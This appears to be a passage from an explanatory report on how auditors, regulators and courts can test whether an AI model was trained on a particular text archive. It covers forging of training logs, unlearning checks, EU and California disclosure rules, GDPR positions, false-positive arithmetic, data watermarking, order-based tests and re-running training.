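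Later work found forging harder than this suggests. In the example, the two records give different gradients at the next step (1.2 and 1.8), so the forger needs a new substitute each time. In a real network, the substitute has to match millions of numbers at once. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2023) gave conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same step. All the checkpoints they sampled met the conditions, including some that would have counted as forgeable under the earlier approach. They also found that small mismatches grow during training into visible differences between the final models. Suliman, Kadhe and colleagues (*Towards a Re-Evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, 2024) found that existing attacks don't match the gradients closely enough to fool a verifier who repeats the steps.

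These replies help an auditor who has the training log and saved checkpoints. An auditor with only the final weights has no training steps to repeat, but can still argue that training without the archive, though it could produce those weights, may be very unlikely to. This argument again requires the range of retrained models, and it can make a removal claim implausible but can't prove one.

### Which verdicts are possible

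How much a failed check proves depends on what the developer claimed. Traces left by an unlearning procedure are strong evidence against a claim of retraining from scratch. A result far outside the range of retrained models is evidence against a claim that the model is equivalent to a retrained one, whether the cause is leftover data or damage from the procedure. To show that the model still contains the archive, the auditor needs evidence closer to recovering its contents, such as knowledge that returns faster than it does in retrained models.

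Passing the test does not certify that the data were removed. Yong and colleagues report a pass only as "no signature" and say that it is not a sufficient guarantee of privacy. A matching weight spectrum proves even less, because Mason-Williams and colleagues showed that a network can learn its task with singular values fixed in advance. A developer could in principle copy the singular values of a retrained model, hold them fixed, and train on the archive anyway. The weight spectra would then match the retrained model's exactly.

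## What the result is worth to a regulator or a court

The main rules on disclosing training data or deleting models rely mostly on developers' own documents, and none requires a statistical test of the weights. A test is most useful where those documents are missing, vague or disputed, and its value then depends on how often it gives a positive result for data the developer never used.

### What developers must disclose

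The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began.

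Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A complete summary could therefore leave out our publisher's website, and it doesn't have to list individual works. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

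The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules, but it will not check whether the developer used a specific work. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission examine a model directly when a developer's documents are insufficient, though the article prescribes no test for training data.

Compliance has been patchy. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, the detail our publisher would most want.

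California's AB 2013, which became section 3111 of the California Civil Code, has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. The law does not require a list of works or any evidence from the model. It also leaves penalties to other laws (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The developer xAI is challenging the law on free-speech grounds. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 but had not published a decision by 28 November, so the requirement remains in force.

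### Erasing data and deleting models

Data-protection law can lead to stronger measures, but it covers only personal data. Velli (2024) notes that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase personal data it processed unlawfully. This might help an author whose contact details are in the archive, but it does little for the publisher's claim to the articles.

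The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. In its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data from it by reasonable means is insignificant for every person concerned (EDPB, 2024). Regulators assessing a claim of anonymity should consider how the developer tested the model against known attacks, including membership inference.

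The EDPB's opinion comes closer than the other rules covered here to accepting a statistical test as evidence. But the developer would use the test to show that its model doesn't leak personal data, and the EDPB notes that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried. Many membership attacks perform near chance on large language models, so a developer could pass them even if it had trained on the data. The opinion doesn't discuss spectra, but the EDPB asks regulators to consider direct access to the model, so evidence from the weights isn't ruled out.

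In draft guidelines from July 2026, the EDPB (2026) proposes three criteria for anonymous data: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Under the draft, showing that a person's data was in a training set can breach the third criterion even if it reveals nothing else about the person, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*. A successful record-level test could therefore have legal consequences for a model that its developer calls anonymous.

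If a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data, regulators can order it to erase the dataset or retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The lawyer Odia Kagan adds that they can order the developer to delete the model itself, if that is proportionate. The law may also change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed to seek a rule that would explicitly let developers train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. This is only a negotiating position, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to adopt its own in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

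The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to delete models. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company, covered face-recognition models built from users' photographs. A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, covered algorithms built from data about children. Both cases concerned how the companies had collected and used the data. The Everalbum order required the company to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but did not require any test of its remaining models.

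### What a positive result means

Suppose auditors investigate 1,000 accusations like the publisher's, and 100 of them are true. A test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 80 of the 100 developers who used the archive and 45 of the 900 who did not. So 80 of the 125 flagged developers, or 64%, used the archive. If differences in date or subject raise the false positive rate to 30%, the test flags 270 developers who did not use the archive, and the share of flagged developers who did falls to 80 of 350, or 23%.

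The probability that a flagged developer used the archive depends partly on how probable that was before the test. Concluding from a 5% false positive rate that the probability is 95% is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The table shows the probability after a positive result for different starting probabilities, assuming a true positive rate of 80%.

| Probability before the test | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 30% |
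|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% | 64% | 23% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 73% |

In most US civil cases, the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not. If we take this literally and start from a 10% probability, the false positive rate has to be below 8.9%. A court wouldn't apply the formula mechanically, but the calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the false positive rate, which most auditors can't measure for the disputed model. For example, at the error rates Zarzecki and colleagues found for dataset inference with real held-out data, a positive result would raise the probability from 10% to only 27%.

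Documents can help by raising the starting probability. If a developer's summary listed the publisher's domain, and this raised the probability from 10% to 50%, a positive result from the test with 5% false positives would then raise it to 94%. A second statistical test may add much less if both tests respond to the age of the articles, because the second may largely repeat the first one's error. If two tests of this quality were independent, positive results from both would raise the probability from 10% to 97%.

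### When the developer rewrites the data

A false positive rate measured on cooperative developers may also mislead a court, because an accused developer has reasons to hide what it used. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes such a dispute as an exchange between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a text, can query the model, and claims that the developer trained on the text. The developer may have reworded the text before training while keeping its meaning. The judge can't see the training data and has to choose a score above which the claim succeeds.

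Ertan and colleagues argue that a test is reliable enough for this setting only if its score barely changes when the developer trains on a reworded version. They fine-tuned language models on original texts and on paraphrases of them, then ran existing membership attacks using the originals. The attacks were clearly weaker on the models trained on paraphrases, although those models answered questions about the content about as well as the models trained on the originals. When fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights, the attacks still worked well above chance, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8, but the scores shifted enough to make a fixed threshold unstable. They conclude that membership inference alone is not sufficient evidence for copyright auditing.

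Their experiments covered only single records and model outputs, and leave open whether pooling scores over several paraphrases of a suspect text would help. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with spectra. Altaf found similar weight updates from two almost entirely different samples of Wikipedia, so evidence about the kind of data might survive rewording, though evidence about particular articles seems less likely to.

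The assumption that a judge can't see the training data is also too strong for some lawsuits. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers it provided. Ertan and colleagues themselves cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US court relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions to rule on training with copyrighted books, without technical analysis of the model.

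The proposed reliability requirement is based on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision on scientific evidence. One factor it lists for judges is a method's known or potential error rate. Ordinary membership tests do poorly on this factor because their error rates vary with the model and the texts. A data owner can avoid much of the problem by building randomness into the data before publishing it.

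### Marking data before publication

Suppose the publisher writes two versions of every abstract, flips a coin to decide which one to publish, and keeps the other secret. If a developer never trained on the published abstracts, the coin flips can't have affected its model. The published version should then be easier for the model to predict about half the time, whatever kinds of text it predicts best. For 500 abstracts, the expected count is 250, with a standard deviation of about 11. A count of 290 or more would happen by chance about twice in 10,000 tries. The auditor needs no held-out set of other articles, because the coin flips make the published and secret versions exchangeable.

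In *Radioactive data* (2020), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues secretly chose a random direction for each class of images and altered the images slightly so that their features shifted along it. Training a classifier on the altered images tends to turn its weights for that class towards the same direction. In a layer with 512 features, the cosine similarity between unrelated weights and a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 or more would occur by chance about three times in a million. By testing the weights for this alignment, the researchers detected their mark with a p-value below 0.0001 even when only 1% of the training images were marked.

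This is the closest method here to the spectral test our publisher wanted, since it looks for a direction in the weights. It works because the owner chose the direction at random, so the auditor can calculate how the test statistic is distributed for models that weren't trained on the marked data, without training any such models. If the network being tested was trained from scratch, the auditor first has to align its features with those of the network used for marking.

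*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model was trained on particular text documents. A language model rewrites each document several times, with a different secret key steering its choice of words in each version. The owner publishes one version of each document and keeps the rest private. To test a suspect model, the auditor subtracts the average perplexity of each document's private versions from that of its published version, then runs a paired t-test on the differences. The test requires the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

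In one experiment, researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens, including four marked benchmarks that appeared once each and made up less than 0.001% of the data apiece. Tests for whether the model had trained on these benchmarks gave p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007, while ordinary membership attacks on single records did no better than chance. The 2024 version of dataset inference detected only two of the four benchmarks, even with unseen questions from the same benchmark as the held-out set.

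The low p-values also assume that the model doesn't happen to give higher probability to the words the key favours. This assumption might fail if a single key marks the whole dataset, because the owner has then made only one random choice. Rastogi and colleagues checked for this by marking other examples with the same keys. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.73, so they found no false positives at the usual 5% threshold. Choosing the published version separately for each document, as in the coin-flip example, would strengthen the guarantee.

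In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) avoid storing many private versions. They publish a paraphrase that is about as predictable as the original under a separate scoring model, then test whether the paraphrase is more predictable, relative to the original, under the suspect model. With 500 documents per dataset, the p-values for used and unused data differed by at least nine orders of magnitude, compared with at most three for Rastogi and colleagues' method. But the *Perturb Your Data* test assumes that the suspect model would match the scoring model on this comparison if it hadn't been trained on the paraphrases. No random choice guarantees this, so a smaller p-value here isn't necessarily stronger evidence in court.

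*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau et al., 2026) describes a test that needs only a model's most likely next tokens. The data's owner adds passages that teach the model to give a secret random response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token has a 1 in 2,457 chance of being among the top 20 predictions of a model that wasn't trained on the passages. The chance of four matches out of four is about 3 in 100 trillion. This false positive rate doesn't depend on how the suspect model behaves, as long as the secrets were random and stayed secret. However, the added passages could be unsuitable for human readers, and a developer's quality filter might remove them.

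All the text experiments used much less training data than a leading model would. Bouaziz and colleagues needed the added passages to make up just under 0.005% of the tokens. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens required the same share, the owner would have to insert nearly 500 million tokens. Later training also weakens the signal. In one of Shetty and colleagues' tests on unmarked Wikipedia text, the AUC of a membership attack fell from 0.85 to 0.55 when they increased the other training text from 500 million tokens to 5 billion. Their watermark still worked with 5 billion tokens of other text, but a test on a commercial model could easily miss a mark. A negative result would therefore mean little, although a positive one would still be strong evidence.

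### Using the order of the data

The order of an archive that is already online may be random enough to help test whether a model trained on it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to a dataset in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to the same dataset in random orders. If the published order was arbitrary, a model that never trained on the dataset is no more likely to score that order highest than any other. When the published order scores higher than 99 random ones, the p-value is 0.01.

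The test suits a benchmark with questions shuffled before release, but not a journal that publishes articles by date, because later articles refer to earlier ones and a model may assign the published order a higher probability even if it was never trained on it. The method also assumes that the developer processed large parts of the dataset together, as Rastogi and colleagues point out. If the developer split the archive into separate articles and mixed them with other text, training would not have exposed the model to their order.

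The order of the data in a training run can show whether a model descends from that run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models remember later training examples better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the data, only models descended from that run should have losses that follow the order. Among more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six. Like a lineage fingerprint, this test can lead an auditor to the public corpus on which an ancestor was trained.

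### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct evidence is a complete record of training that someone else can check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give a verifier the data, the code and regular checkpoints. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and sees whether the weights match. The developer must commit to a random seed in advance so that it can't try many and pick a convenient one. Because models temporarily overfit to recent data, the verifier can also check whether each checkpoint predicts unusually well the data it was reportedly just trained on.

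How much of the training run the verifier must repeat depends on where in the run the developer might have used an undisclosed archive. Suppose the log has 1,000 intervals, and the developer used the archive in ten of them. Re-running 50 random intervals would give the verifier only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the verifier would need to re-run about 260 intervals, roughly a quarter of the run. If the developer had spread the archive evenly over all the intervals, any one of them would include some of it, but the effect on the weights would be smaller and easier to mistake for numerical error.

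Such errors arise because different processors round calculations differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) record rounding decisions during training so that a verifier can repeat the training exactly. This worked across three types of graphics processor, but only for models no larger than the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Exact repetition would also make a log harder to forge, since the verifier would no longer have to tolerate small mismatches.

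Checkpoints also take a lot of storage. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes in bf16, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 140 terabytes, not counting optimiser state. The verifier must also see the training data, which the developer may consider a trade secret. An independent verifier bound to confidentiality could help with that, but the check still requires the developer to have kept a log.

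| Approach | Access needed | Works for an archive already online? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked images | Weights | No | Altering the images before release |
| Marked text | Token probabilities, or top predictions for a secret response | No | Rewriting or adding text before release, and keeping secrets |
| Order of a published dataset | Token probabilities | Yes, if the order was arbitrary and training preserved it | Running the model on many shuffled copies |
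| Order of a training run | Token probabilities, and the suspected ancestor's data order | Yes, if the ancestor's developer shuffled the data and kept the order | Running the model on a sample of the ancestor's data |
| Re-run training log | Data, code, checkpoints and suitable hardware | Yes, if the developer kept records during training | Storage, repeated training and confidentiality |

### Choosing a method and wording the result

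An auditor's report should state what the test measured. It should not estimate how likely it is that the developer used the archive, because that judgment belongs to whoever weighs all the evidence. The wording below assumes a positive result that passed the relevant controls, and the numbers are examples.

| Claim | Access | Most suitable method | Wording the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
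| The developer used this article | Training data | Search for exact and near copies | "The training data contains this article." |
| The developer used this article | Outputs only | Long word-for-word completion, checked against unrelated models | "The model reproduces this passage, so it probably trained on the article or a close copy." |
| The developer used this archive | Token probabilities; owner marked the text | Paired comparison with unpublished versions | "A model not trained on the marked text would give a result this strong less than once in 1,000 times." |
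| The developer used this archive | Token probabilities; unmarked text in an arbitrary order | Comparison with shuffled orders | "The model prefers the published order to all 99 random ones (p = 0.01)." |
| The developer used this archive | Token probabilities; unmarked text and a held-out set | Dataset inference with placebo data and control models | "The model distinguishes the archive from the held-out articles more than any control model did." |
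| The developer used this archive in fine-tuning | Base and fine-tuned weights | Comparison of the update with updates from matched runs | "The update is closer to those trained with the archive than to those trained on similar journals." |
| The model inherited this archive from another model | Weights of both models; the ancestor's corpus | Lineage fingerprint, then a search of the corpus | "The model descends from one whose training data contains the archive." |
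| The developer used this kind of data | Base and fine-tuned weights | Similarity of whole updates, with leading directions as leads | "The update resembles those from training on academic articles." |
| The model memorised individual records | Weights and known training records | Membership attack with shadow models; stable rank only for screening | "This attack identifies 4% of known training records at a false positive rate of 1%." |
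| The developer retrained without the archive | Full log and checkpoints | Re-running random intervals | "The disclosed data reproduces every interval we checked." |
| The unlearned model no longer contains the archive | Weights and several retrained models | Comparison of relearning speed | "The model relearns the archive faster than retrained models do, which suggests that some of it remains." |
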